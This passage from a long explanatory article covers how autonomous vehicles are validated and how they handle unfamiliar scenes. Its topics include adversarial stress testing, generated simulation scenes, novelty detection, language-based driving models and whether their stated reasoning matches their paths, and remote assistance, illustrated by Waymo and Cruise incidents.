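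Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. At each step, the program chose how the pedestrians accelerated and how large the errors in the car's sensor readings were. It lost more points the further these choices were from normal. If a run ended without a collision, the program lost 10,000 points, plus more for every metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian. The collision itself carried no penalty. The scoring therefore strongly favoured runs that ended in a collision, and more weakly favoured those with ordinary-looking behaviour.

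The search found collisions by exploiting a weakness in the driving model, which ignored pedestrians until they were in the road. The researchers already knew about this weakness, so the result shows that the search works, but not that it can find failures its designers don't expect. The simulated pedestrians also kept a constant speed and direction on average, whatever the car did, so the "most likely" collision was the most likely one for people who pay no attention to traffic.

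The method also tends to find crashes that no driver could have avoided and to keep finding the same types, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019). Corso and colleagues built knowledge about driving into the search and found a wider range of failures. Researchers are still working on how to account for blame, as in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

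Lee also describes a version that compares two systems and looks for situations where only one fails. This could be very useful after a software update, because the search would concentrate on whatever the new version had made worse. The search could still find only failures the simulator can produce.

### Dense reinforcement learning

Importance sampling is difficult on long drives because the weights from each step multiply. Suppose a simulated drive has 1,000 steps and the tester alters the traffic a little at every step, and each step multiplies the run's weight by either 1.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. A typical run would end with a weight of about one billionth. The estimate would depend on a few runs with enormous weights, which the tester would almost certainly never see. If the tester altered only two steps, every run's weight would be between 0.64 and 1.44.

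In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023, Feng and colleagues trained a program to control the vehicles around the car under test. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good results, to teach it when a dangerous manoeuvre would be most informative. They removed uneventful moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones, such as when another driver runs a red light. The surrounding vehicles then drove normally most of the time and made dangerous manoeuvres only at critical moments. Importance weights corrected the estimated crash rate for these added manoeuvres.

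The team tested the method with real cars on two tracks in Michigan, one urban and one highway. The cars drove among virtual vehicles, according to the University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023). Feng and colleagues reported that the method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The university's article gives a 99.99% reduction in test miles, or a factor of 10,000.

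At that rate, 27,500 miles would provide as much information as 275 million ordinary ones, but only about the crashes that the virtual traffic could cause. O'Kelly and colleagues' much smaller gain isn't directly comparable, because they measured a different event in a different simulator.

*TeraSim* (2025) develops this approach into a larger traffic simulator intended to find "unknown unsafe events". It can produce several improbable events in one continuous drive. The surrounding traffic reacts to the car under test, so different driving systems run into different problems. This is better than a fixed catalogue of tests, which a developer can eventually learn to pass.

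The events are unknown in the sense that nobody wrote them down beforehand. A simulator like this might well reveal that a car makes a mistake when a cyclist swerves just as a van brakes, because the simulator already contains cyclists and vans. It could have generated the towed pickup case only if its designers had allowed a towed vehicle to stay at an angle on a straight road, and a designer who had thought of that would already have foreseen most of the problem.

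### Generated scenes and the Waymo World Model

A generative model can add things to simulated scenes that its operators never built by hand. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, which produces artificial driving scenes. It uses Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a large and varied collection of videos to generate interactive 3D environments. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce lidar data as well as camera images, so that the driving software receives both. A company spokeswoman told TTNews that older simulators are limited by the data cars collect on the road, whereas this one can simulate situations Waymo's fleet has never observed.

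Engineers can control a scene in three ways. They can describe it in words, for example to change the weather or the time of day. They can arrange the road, traffic signals and other road users. Or they can change what the Waymo does, to find out what would have happened if it had driven on instead of yielding. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo's sensors would have recorded. The company considers this the most realistic option because it starts from real footage.

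The published examples include a tornado, an elephant, a lion, a car-sized tumbleweed and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex. A test fleet might drive for centuries without meeting some of them. Waymo says the model will help it expand to new places, and Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) repeated the claim.

Waymo's evidence consists of demonstrations. In its post, the company doesn't say how many faults the generated scenes have exposed, or how closely its cars' behaviour in them matches their behaviour in similar scenes on the road. Waymo could measure that match by holding back recordings of real surprises, generating the same situations from written descriptions and comparing how the cars behave in each.

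The lidar data especially need this kind of check. Genie learned from video, which contains no laser measurements, and Waymo presumably has few real scans of elephants to compare with the generated ones. A convincing picture of a glass bus shelter, for example, could come with lidar reflections that real glass wouldn't produce, and the car would then pass a test it should have failed.

One of the videos shows a suburban cul-de-sac under floodwater, with furniture floating in it. About ten weeks after Waymo published it, one of the company's cars drove into the flood in San Antonio. Waymo hasn't said whether it had tested its cars in generated floods or how they performed. But a test in the cul-de-sac might have missed the San Antonio defect, which concerned faster roads.

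Somebody also has to decide what counts as passing, because the scene the model generates doesn't specify it. Hitting the elephant is clearly a failure, but it is less obvious how close the car may drive to the animal, or whether the car should wait for it to leave.

A generator is also limited by its training videos and by what people ask for. An engineer who types "elephant", for example, has already thought of that case. The generator may add details that nobody requested, and some of those could be useful surprises. Engineers could widen the search by having another program write thousands of strange prompts, but that program would also have learned from existing descriptions.

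### Testing a pogo stick

A team could have found the pogo stick example before Brandom named it by listing the ways people move and checking, for each one, whether its prediction software relied on the assumption that people walk. The list would probably have included skateboards and stilts, and perhaps pogo sticks. Once the pogo stick was on the list, the rest of the process would have been fairly routine.

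Engineers would first have to model the hop. A rider who rises 30 centimetres is in the air for about half a second, during which a car doing 25 mph travels 5.5 metres. The rider can't change course in the air, so the next landing point is quite predictable after take-off. Each new push off the ground is harder to predict, and so are falls, which may send the rider and the stick in different directions. The simulation in Koren and colleagues' crosswalk test represented only pedestrians' positions on the ground, so they could not hop.

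With a suitable model, a stress test could vary how a pogo stick rider lands and falls until the car failed. A generative model could produce camera and lidar data showing riders of different sizes, in different clothes and at night. For track tests, engineers could build a hopping dummy, or combine a real car with a virtual rider, as the Michigan team did with virtual traffic.

Importance sampling would require an estimate of how often pogo stick riders appear on the road, and nobody has one. For a single rare scene, a generous upper limit on its frequency may be enough. If a car meets a rider at most once in 10 million miles and fails in one of every 10,000 encounters, it will average at most one such failure per 100 billion miles. The team could then move on to something more urgent. But this calculation doesn't limit the failure rate from all the other rare situations a car could encounter.

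Even this programme would leave much about pogo sticks untested. A dummy can't show how a real rider would react to an approaching car, and the team might never think to test two riders racing each other. How much the programme helped with other unusual pedestrians would depend on how the team fixed the software. Adding "pogo stick" to the software's list of labels would do very little for a person on stilts, but making the car slow down for anyone who moves differently from its predictions might help with both pogo stick riders and people on stilts.

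## Recognising and avoiding what the software has never seen

A car can avoid hitting someone on a pogo stick without recognising the pogo stick, as long as it detects that something solid is in the way and measures how it moves. Developers therefore back up object recognition with methods that work on any obstacle. They also build alarms for unfamiliar scenes and models that are supposed to interpret those scenes.

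### Detecting obstacles without naming them

Lidar offers the most direct way to detect unfamiliar objects. Each laser pulse travels until it hits something, so it shows where an obstacle is and that the space before it is empty. Software removes the points on the road surface, groups the rest into clumps and tracks each clump over time. A pogo stick rider would be a clump about two metres tall, and the car could steer round it without identifying it. If Uber's software had tracked Elaine Herzberg this way, it wouldn't have lost the record of her movement every time it relabelled her.

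Many systems store the result as an occupancy grid, which divides the space around the car into small cells and marks each one as occupied, free or unknown. In occupancy prediction, a trained model fills in the cells that the sensors can't see, or estimates the whole grid from camera images. *OC-SOP* (Cao and Behnke, 2025) describes a version that infers the scene's shape and the labels for its contents together.

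A grid can include things that an object detector leaves out. *VoxDet* (2025) points out that object detection datasets usually cover only a few main kinds of object, such as cars and people. But a learned grid still depends on its training data. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* that existing methods can miss or misinterpret unfamiliar objects. Their system also scores how unfamiliar each part of the grid is. It gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar cell a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one 65.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

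Combining sensors helps. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that lidar measures shape, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar measures speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust.

### Where shape and position are not enough

An occupancy grid shows where a pogo stick rider is now, but the car also has to allow for where the rider might land next. Suppose the car assumes that the rider could move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. After two seconds, the rider could be anywhere in a circle 12 metres across, which is wider than three traffic lanes. A car that kept out of every such circle would freeze beside a busy sidewalk. *Don't double it* (2026), a study of road users hidden from view, warns that planning for the highest possible risk can cause deadlocks in dense traffic and make the car dangerously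 unpredictable to others.

Slowing down is more practical. If a car takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 m/s², it needs about 15 metres to stop from 25 mph but less than 4 metres from 10 mph. At the lower speed, it can get fairly close to the rider without having to predict the next hop.

In other scenes, the right response depends on what something means as well as the space it occupies. An officer who waves traffic on takes up almost the same space as one who holds up a hand to stop it. Floodwater is flat, so the space above it looks like clear road. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a burning vehicle. The lanes around it may be empty, but an autonomous car should turn round or take another route.

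Smoke and plastic bags cause the opposite problem, because they can show up as obstacles although a car could drive through them. Radar passes through smoke, so a car can identify smoke by comparing its sensors. Bags are harder to judge, because an empty bag and one full of rubble can look much the same to cameras and lidar, and braking sharply for an empty one risks a collision from behind.

### Out-of-distribution detection

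An out-of-distribution detector is an alarm for inputs unlike the training data. It works in three steps:

1. Score the input. The software calculates how unusual the scene is, for example from how much the sensor data differ from the training data, or from how badly its recent predictions have failed.
2. Compare the score with a threshold. Developers choose the threshold in advance, using test data.
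3. Respond. The car slows down, leaves wider margins or hands the decision to a person.

A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar scenes but also sets off more false alarms. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) describes a common way to compare detectors by setting each threshold to catch 95% of the anomalies and measuring how often normal inputs set off the alarm. A perfect detector would score 0% and a useless one about 95%.

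Prediction errors look like a promising way to detect a pogo stick rider. The car predicts where everyone will be, checks the predictions a moment later and raises an alarm if the errors grow. A rider's hopping would trigger this alarm even if the rider looked ordinary. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) points out that the method needs little computing and works with any prediction model. But some ordinary traffic is also hard to predict, so *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) allows for normal errors switching between patterns before it looks for a change.

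Both studies weigh the delay before a true alarm against the average time between false ones. Suppose the software checks its predictions ten times a second, and a check fails 5% of the time in ordinary traffic but 50% of the time near a pogo stick rider. If three failures in a row trigger the alarm, it goes off on average 1.4 seconds after the rider appears, but it also goes off falsely about every 14 minutes. Requiring five in a row cuts false alarms to one in 94 hours but raises the average delay to 6.2 seconds, in which a car at 25 mph travels 69 metres. These figures assume independent checks, but real errors tend to come in runs, which would make false alarms more frequent.

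### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that 100 out of 10 million scenes are novel, and that a detector catches 95% of them and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of the others. It produces 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. If each scene is one second of driving, a false alarm occurs about every 17 minutes and a true one about every 29 hours.

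A car cannot brake hard at every alarm, because doing so three or four times an hour would cause more rear-end crashes. Even gentle stops that often would hold up traffic.

With about 105 false alarms for every true one, a response is worthwhile if it does at least 105 times as much good in a novel scene as harm in an ordinary one. Easing off the accelerator may well meet that threshold, but an emergency stop in dense traffic probably doesn't, especially since many novel scenes are harmless. It therefore makes sense to slow down a little on weak evidence but brake hard only on much stronger evidence.

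A second detector could supply some of that evidence. If it also caught 95% of novel scenes and wrongly confirmed only 1% of the false alarms, 90 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain. This large improvement depends on the two detectors failing for different reasons, which cameras and lasers don't do when they face clear glass.

A related kind of monitor performed much worse in tests than the one in this example. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested monitors that warn when a driving model's plan is likely to cause a collision. With the threshold set to allow one false alarm every two minutes, the monitor it examined most closely caught only 34–54% of the dangerous episodes. With one false alarm every 30 seconds, it caught 71–84%. The test used recorded drives, so no car followed the plans. It also covered only 50 minutes of driving,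 which is too little to measure a rate as low as one false alarm an hour.

Even a perfect novelty detector couldn't determine what the car should do next, and it wouldn't flag a flood if the training data included floods.

### Driving models that use language

A vision-language model learns from a vast number of images and texts, most of them unrelated to driving. Developers hope that its knowledge of fires, floods and police officers will carry over to the road. A driving version, often called a vision-language-action model, also produces a path for the car. Many of these models first write a chain of thought, which is short reasoning such as "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk".

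Waymo's research model *EMMA* (2024) was an early example. It was built on Google's Gemini and planned the car's path from camera images, the car's recent movement and a route command. Its planned position after five seconds was on average 0.54 metres from where the car actually went, compared with 0.63 metres for the best earlier model. In a separate test, chain-of-thought reasoning improved planning by 6.7%. Most of that gain came from naming the important objects and choosing a manoeuvre, while describing the scene added nothing.

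Ordinary driving dominates such averages. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides 4,021 short recordings from Waymo's logs for testing rare situations, including flooded roads, fires, animals and uniformed people directing traffic. In a sample of 6.4 million miles, automatic searches picked out about 0.1% of the driving, and human reviewers narrowed this to 0.03% of the driving. The searches used rules for known categories and Gemini to look for particular objects, so the collection probably represents rare situations better than unforeseen ones.

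Human raters scored three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10. A model receives the score of the rated path that its plan matches best, with a minimum of 4. The best entry, a language-based model called Poutine, scored 7.99. UniPlan, which doesn't use a language model, scored 7.78 and beat the other two language-based models in the comparison. The scoring is lenient enough that, at 25 mph or more, a plan can be 1.8 metres to one side of the rated path after five seconds without losing any points. That distance can easily be the difference between a near miss and a collision.

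*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from NVIDIA, reports a wider range of tests. Its model writes a sentence or two linking what it has detected to a driving decision, then generates a path. NVIDIA compared it with a version that had the same driving data but produced only paths. In the open-loop tests in the table below, the software only planned a path for a recorded drive. In the simulations, it drove a simulated car.

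| Model | Test | Comparison model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA | Open-loop, mostly ordinary drives | 0.63 m error at 5 seconds | 0.54 m |
| Poutine, in Xu and colleagues | Open-loop, rare scenes | UniPlan, score 7.78 | 7.99 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | Open-loop, difficult scenes | 0.99 m average error, best of six paths | 0.87 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | Simulation, 75 difficult scenes | Left the road in 17% | 11% |
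| Alpamayo-R1 | Same simulation | Close encounter in 4% | 3% |

The most convincing simulation result is that the car left the road less often. The difference in close encounters is about one scene in 75, well within the margin of error. Other road users in the simulator followed their recorded paths whatever the car did, so the test couldn't measure how well the model interacts with them. NVIDIA also drove a test car through city streets without human intervention, but doesn't report the distance or number of runs.

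Writing the reasoning takes time. Alpamayo-R1 needed 99 milliseconds to produce a plan on a powerful graphics processor, compared with 29 without reasoning. At 25 mph, a car travels about 80 centimetres in the extra 70 milliseconds, which seems acceptable if the reasoning improves the plan. In June, NVIDIA (2026) announced a newer model, Alpamayo 2 Super, with 32 billion parameters. NVIDIA suggests using it offline, where speed matters less, for tasks such as teaching smaller models or assessing their driving.

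Waymo considers vision-language models too slow for real-time control and too weak in spatial awareness to drive on their own. Its system combines a fast part, which merges data from all the sensors, with a slower language-based part that supplies hints about the meaning of a scene. The full models are too big for a car, so the company trains smaller ones to imitate them. A separate validation layer then checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. This should stop many bad plans, but it could still approve a path past a burning vehicle if the path is clear and legal.

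Waymo told Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), that pure end-to-end systems could not meet its safety standard at its scale. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing such systems and claim that these systems can reason like humans. Waymo's own design hasn't solved the problem either. The company says the language part of its design is for situations such as interpreting an officer's hand signals, but in May 2026 one of its cars drove on after losing sight of an officer who had told it to stop.

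### Does the reasoning control the driving?

Optimists think broad training gives driving software the common sense that Marcus says it lacks. In a talk published by AI Engineer, Waymo's Jyh-Jing Hwang showed Gemini correctly interpreting an unusual road scene and argued that today's foundation models "generalize well in these kind of rare events". Sceptics object that a model can produce a plausible explanation without basing its driving on it.

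Some results suggest that broad training helps. On nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives, EMMA had an average error of 0.32 metres when it started from Gemini's training and 0.37 metres when it started from scratch. But a simple model that used the car's own motion instead of camera images achieved 0.35 metres on the same test, so the test can't show much about common sense.

Training a model to drive may also damage what it had already learned. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on which things in a scene affected the car and what would happen if those things changed. For example, a green light may be the reason the car is moving, while a pedestrian beside the crosswalk would matter only after stepping into the road. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than chance. Driving models scored 2 to 34 percentage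 points below the general-purpose models they were built on. Across the models, those that answered more accurately did not tend to predict better paths, although 13 is a small sample for detecting such a relationship.

Researchers have also tested whether a model's reasoning affects its plan. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found that removing chain-of-thought reasoning from a model's training barely changed its planning, whereas removing information about the car's motion and route made planning much worse. It concluded that the reasoning might be a by-product of training that has little effect on the plan.

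In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four finished models more directly. They changed the meaning of a model's reasoning, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", but kept the images the same. They measured how much the path moved, after subtracting the effect of rewording the text without changing its meaning. In Alpamayo-1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's model, the most effective change moved the path about 19% as far as blanking out the cameras did. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, responded more strongly to deleting the reasoning or replacing it with meaningless filler than to changing what it said.

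The researchers also checked whether unedited paths matched the direction given in the models' reasoning. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes, but Alpamayo-1.5's did so in only 71 of 155, slightly worse than chance. The second result may exaggerate the problem, because the test looked only at where the path ended. A car that moves left around a parked truck and then returns to its lane could end up on either side. AutoVLA's high score does not necessarily show that its reasoning influenced its path, since both could follow from the same driving instruction.

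NVIDIA's own experiments show that a model can get better at reasoning without its driving matching that reasoning more closely. When NVIDIA rewarded Alpamayo-R1 only for better reasoning, its reasoning score rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but its score for consistency between reasoning and driving fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for consistency raised the consistency score to 0.85, so training can strengthen the match, at least by the measure NVIDIA trained on.

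A driving model's written reasoning seems to affect how it drives, contrary to the strongest claim that it is irrelevant. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) reports that editing this text changes the path of NVIDIA's driving models, and that adjusting how strongly the text influences them improves their driving. It reports the best published result on the hidden test set of Waymo's rare-scene benchmark. It also cites a finding that fewer than half of one driving model's explanations match the scene, so making a car follow its reasoning more closely would sometimes make it drive worse.

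Broad training could also improve driving even if the written reasoning doesn't control the car. Learning to explain a scene may give a model better internal representations, which then produce a better path regardless of the text. A passenger would benefit either way, but an investigator who treated the text as a record of why the car crashed could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

Developers are trying to make models' explanations match their driving more closely. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) trains models on explanations taken from the steps of a rule-based planner, instead of explanations written afterwards. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies monitors that compare a model's stated decision with its path while it is driving. Such a monitor could detect when a car keeps going after its model outputs "stop", but not when the model misinterprets the scene and the car follows the resulting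 decision.

A better test of common sense would leave a whole kind of situation, such as floods, out of the driving data and then compare how models with and without broad training drive through it in a simulator. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) could provide some of the scenes. It has more than 230, with road users that follow written instructions and react to the car, and in some scenes the car must obey a traffic officer.

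## Stopping safely and asking a person for help

However good its driving model is, a driverless car will still meet scenes it can't handle. Companies therefore give it a fallback, which usually has five steps:

1. Detect the problem. The software notices that it has reached the edge of its operational design domain, for example, or that it can't find an acceptable path.
2. Choose a minimal risk condition. A parking space or a wide shoulder is best. If neither is within reach, the car may settle for the lane it is in.
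3. Stop there.
4. Ask for remote assistance. The car sends a person its camera images and a question.
5. Send someone. If advice doesn't help, field staff or a tow truck must come and move the car.

In early 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how their remote staff work. Replying for Aurora, a maker of driverless trucks, Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if nobody responds to a truck's request for help, the truck should still carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. The robotaxi company Motional described almost the whole sequence in its reply, from the controlled stop to the field staff.

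Waymo's cars often send requests for help before they stop. According to Waymo's reply, they send them even when they could confidently proceed, and they resolve the vast majority of these requests themselves before anyone answers.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

A remote assistant advises a car rather than steering and braking it as a remote driver would. When a Motional car is blocked at a pickup point, for instance, it stops and proposes a plan. The assistant can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around the jam. The car makes the lane changes only if its own sensors show they are safe.

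*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, summarises the replies and adds figures the companies supplied later. The delay in the table is the time a signal takes to travel one way between the vehicle and the person.

| Company | Can remote staff move the vehicle? | One-way delay, in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140, at worst 500 |
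| Motional | No | 300 to the agent, 80 back |
| Nuro | No | 200 |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Not given |
| Waymo | They can prompt it forward at 2 mph, but had never done so outside training | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | No | At worst 333 |

Delay matters most for remote driving. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, the car receives the driver's response half a second after an event on the road, even if the driver reacts instantly. In that time a car travels 16 metres at 70 mph but only about 2 metres at 10 mph, so Tesla's speed limit makes sense.

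A remote assistant's thinking time is usually much longer than the signal delay. Waymo says its cars typically get an answer within seconds. If that means five seconds, a car at 70 mph covers more than 150 metres before the advice arrives. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why*, Andrew Hawkins of The Verge suggests that such delays contributed to Waymo's trouble on freeways, from which it has since withdrawn. Waymo replies that remote assistance was never meant for avoiding collisions, which is the car's job. A car at freeway speed therefore has to handle the first few seconds of any surprise without human help.

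Markey's office criticises Waymo for using agents in the Philippines. The agents' Philippine driving licences are a better reason for concern than the extra tenth of a second their signals take, which hardly matters for advice. However, Waymo says it trains these agents in local road rules and reserves the most complex tasks for staff in the United States.

The agents also see the street only through the car's sensors, so a van that hides a police officer from the car hides the officer from them too. Waymo's agents don't watch any car continuously, and each request goes to someone from a general pool. An agent who joins after the officer is out of view may not know that the officer told the car to wait.

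All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But the report describes a case, investigated by the NTSB, in which a Waymo drove past a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. A car can easily reject a path that a cyclist is about to cross, because it can detect the cyclist. It is much less able to check an answer about what a scene means, because it often asks for help when it can't interpret the scene itself.

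### When stopping is the hazard

A minimal risk condition need not be very safe. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith says he has pushed for four years to add a "floor" to the concept in SAE International's standard. Level 4 of the standard covers systems that can reach a minimal risk condition without human help. Smith says that if a car simply pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't, it arguably belongs in Level 3, where a person must be ready to take over.

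The Waymo that strayed onto US 101 in October 2025 shows why a floor would be useful. Stopping was consistent with its operational design domain, which excluded freeways, but it left the car in a live lane with no shoulder. The crash happened 2 minutes and 18 seconds after the car stopped, according to Waymo's crash report to NHTSA, which Understanding AI reviewed. That was long enough to get advice, but advice wouldn't have moved the car unless its software accepted a path along the freeway.

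Waymo's 2 mph tool is meant for a car that has stopped beside a shoulder on a fast road, so it wouldn't have helped here either. Driving slowly to the next exit with the hazard lights flashing might well have been safer than stopping. A car can do that only if its designers allow it to leave its domain to escape danger.

Moving after a crash can be more dangerous than staying still. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard, but she ended up underneath it. Its software misclassified the collision and began to pull the car over, which would have been sensible after a minor bump. The car dragged her about 20 feet at 7 mph (Wessling, 2024, *Driverless Waymo AV collides with bicyclist in SF accident*).

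At that speed, a car covers 20 feet in about two seconds, so a remote assistant could have prevented the dragging only if the car had waited for permission to move. California revoked Cruise's permits after officials said the company had withheld footage of the manoeuvre, a claim Cruise disputed.

Two years later, a Waymo made the opposite mistake. A teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out while the car was moving. The car braked hard but ran over his foot at 4 mph, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes until emergency services lifted the car off. His foot wasn't broken.

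Understanding AI suspects that Waymo's engineers had studied the Cruise crash and made their cars less likely to move after a collision. However, Waymo told Markey that its cars are designed to pull over when they detect a collision, whether or not an operator has confirmed it. Either that rule has exceptions or it failed in Scottsdale. Neither staying put nor pulling over is a safe default, because the right choice depends on where the injured person is, which a human driver would get out to check.

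Stopping can also expose passengers to danger. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports that vandalism left a passenger helpless inside a Waymo.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Traffic lights went dark, and Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymos stopped in the middle of intersections, where other drivers had to swerve round them.

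The cars already had a suitable rule, which was to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution when its service was new, and it had worked in smaller power cuts. This time so many cars asked at once that a backlog formed, and the cars waiting for answers added to the traffic jams.

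SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, says more than 1,500 Waymos stalled. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* instead reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, a figure city officials took from Waymo's data. The count of stoppages is more plausible because one car can stop several times, and Lautier's *Des robotaxis Waymo à court de batterie bloquent San Francisco* reports that Waymo had only about a thousand cars in the whole Bay Area seven months later.

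In at least 63 cases, somebody had to retrieve a car by hand, and emergency workers did this at least twice. Three Waymos directly hindered emergency services. SFCTA says they delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the power cut.

City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and were once on hold for 53 minutes, KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports. Waymo paused its service and told the cars to pull over so it could bring them back in waves. Towing continued for hours before the service resumed on Sunday afternoon, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

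Waymo then began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross dark intersections more decisively. By the time of a city hearing in March 2026, it had also changed how it prioritises problems and given its hotline staff more training. It declined to tell the hearing how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many vehicles it has per remote operator or when it would increase capacity.

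### How a backlog forms

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 vehicles ask for help at once, 50 operators are on duty, and each request takes two minutes. The operators can answer 25 requests a minute, so the backlog takes 40 minutes to clear. The average vehicle waits 19 minutes before an operator looks at its request.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, compared with one for every 20 in the example. None of the other six companies told Markey how many agents it uses.

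| Vehicles asking at once | Time per request | Operators | Time to clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 minutes | 50 | 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 2 minutes | 70 | 29 minutes |
| 1,000 | 15 seconds | 70 | 4 minutes |
| 3,000 | 2 minutes | 70 | 86 minutes |

Every row except the first uses Waymo's number of agents and assumes that all of them can drop their other work and handle any kind of request. In practice, Waymo certifies agents for particular tasks, and its other cities still need some of the agents.

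The length of the delay depends heavily on how long each request takes. Waymo says its agents typically spend only seconds on each one, and at 15 seconds they would finish a single round of requests in four minutes. The trouble in December lasted far longer, so either the requests took more time than usual or the cars kept sending them.

Repeated requests for help can overwhelm a team that normally has operators to spare. If each of 1,000 cars asks once every two hours and each answer takes two minutes, about 17 of the company's 50 operators are busy on average. If a power cut makes every car ask once every half hour, the company needs 67 operators to keep up. With only 50, the backlog grows by about 500 requests an hour while that rate lasts.

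The order of answers to requests for help also matters. Smith noticed in pictures of the power cut that some robotaxis were blocking others. If three cars are stuck in a line, advice to the second and third is useless until the first has moved, but a system that treats every car separately may well answer the third one first. Smith suspects that poor handling of requests made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have. Waymo's later change to its priorities fits his suspicion, although the company hasn't said that poor handling was the cause.

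### The fireworks of 4 July 2026

More than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for the Independence Day fireworks. Unlike the power cut, this event was scheduled. Lautier reports that Waymo reduced its service near the waterfront and put a representative in the city's emergency centre. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* also mentions a geofence, a virtual boundary used to manage traffic.

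The cars got stuck anyway when the crowd went home. There is no official count of them. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* reports around a dozen, while ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports dozens and quotes a witness who saw about 20.

Heavy traffic, crowds and road closures had left the cars with nowhere to go, and many people in the area lost phone service. Some cars stood still so long that their batteries ran flat. Tow trucks then couldn't get through the same traffic, and removing some of the cars took three to four hours. According to Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*, some people spent more than three hours stuck behind Waymos.

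A shortage of remote assistants can't explain delays of several hours. Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that Waymo has only a few dozen, too few for 100 cars that all get stuck together, but if each car needed two minutes of advice, 70 assistants could help all 100 in three minutes. Koopman also said that a car without a connection can't get help at all, which better explains that evening's delays. Even with a connection, a car can't follow advice to pull over if traffic leaves it no room, and a remote assistant can't recharge a flat battery.

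Waymo designs its cars to find a place to pull over if they lose contact. This works for a single car on an ordinary street, but a crowd can overload the phone network and fill every space at the kerb at the same time.

Other Waymos that night failed to stop when they should have. *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that at least two drove over lit fireworks. An empty one caught fire, and one carrying passengers stalled at the next intersection. More remote staff would have made no difference if the software didn't recognise the danger.

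Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion" and promised to learn from the events, but SlashGear found no account of the events on the company's channels. Mayor Daniel Lurie asked California for stricter rules and warned that stalled cars could also block ambulances and fire engines in a major emergency.

### How much human help can do

In the original pogo stick problem, a remote assistant who had never seen anyone bounce through a crosswalk would still understand the scene almost at once and tell the car to wait. A team of 70 can easily answer such questions one at a time. The answers can also improve the software, because Motional trains it on plans that its agents have reviewed.

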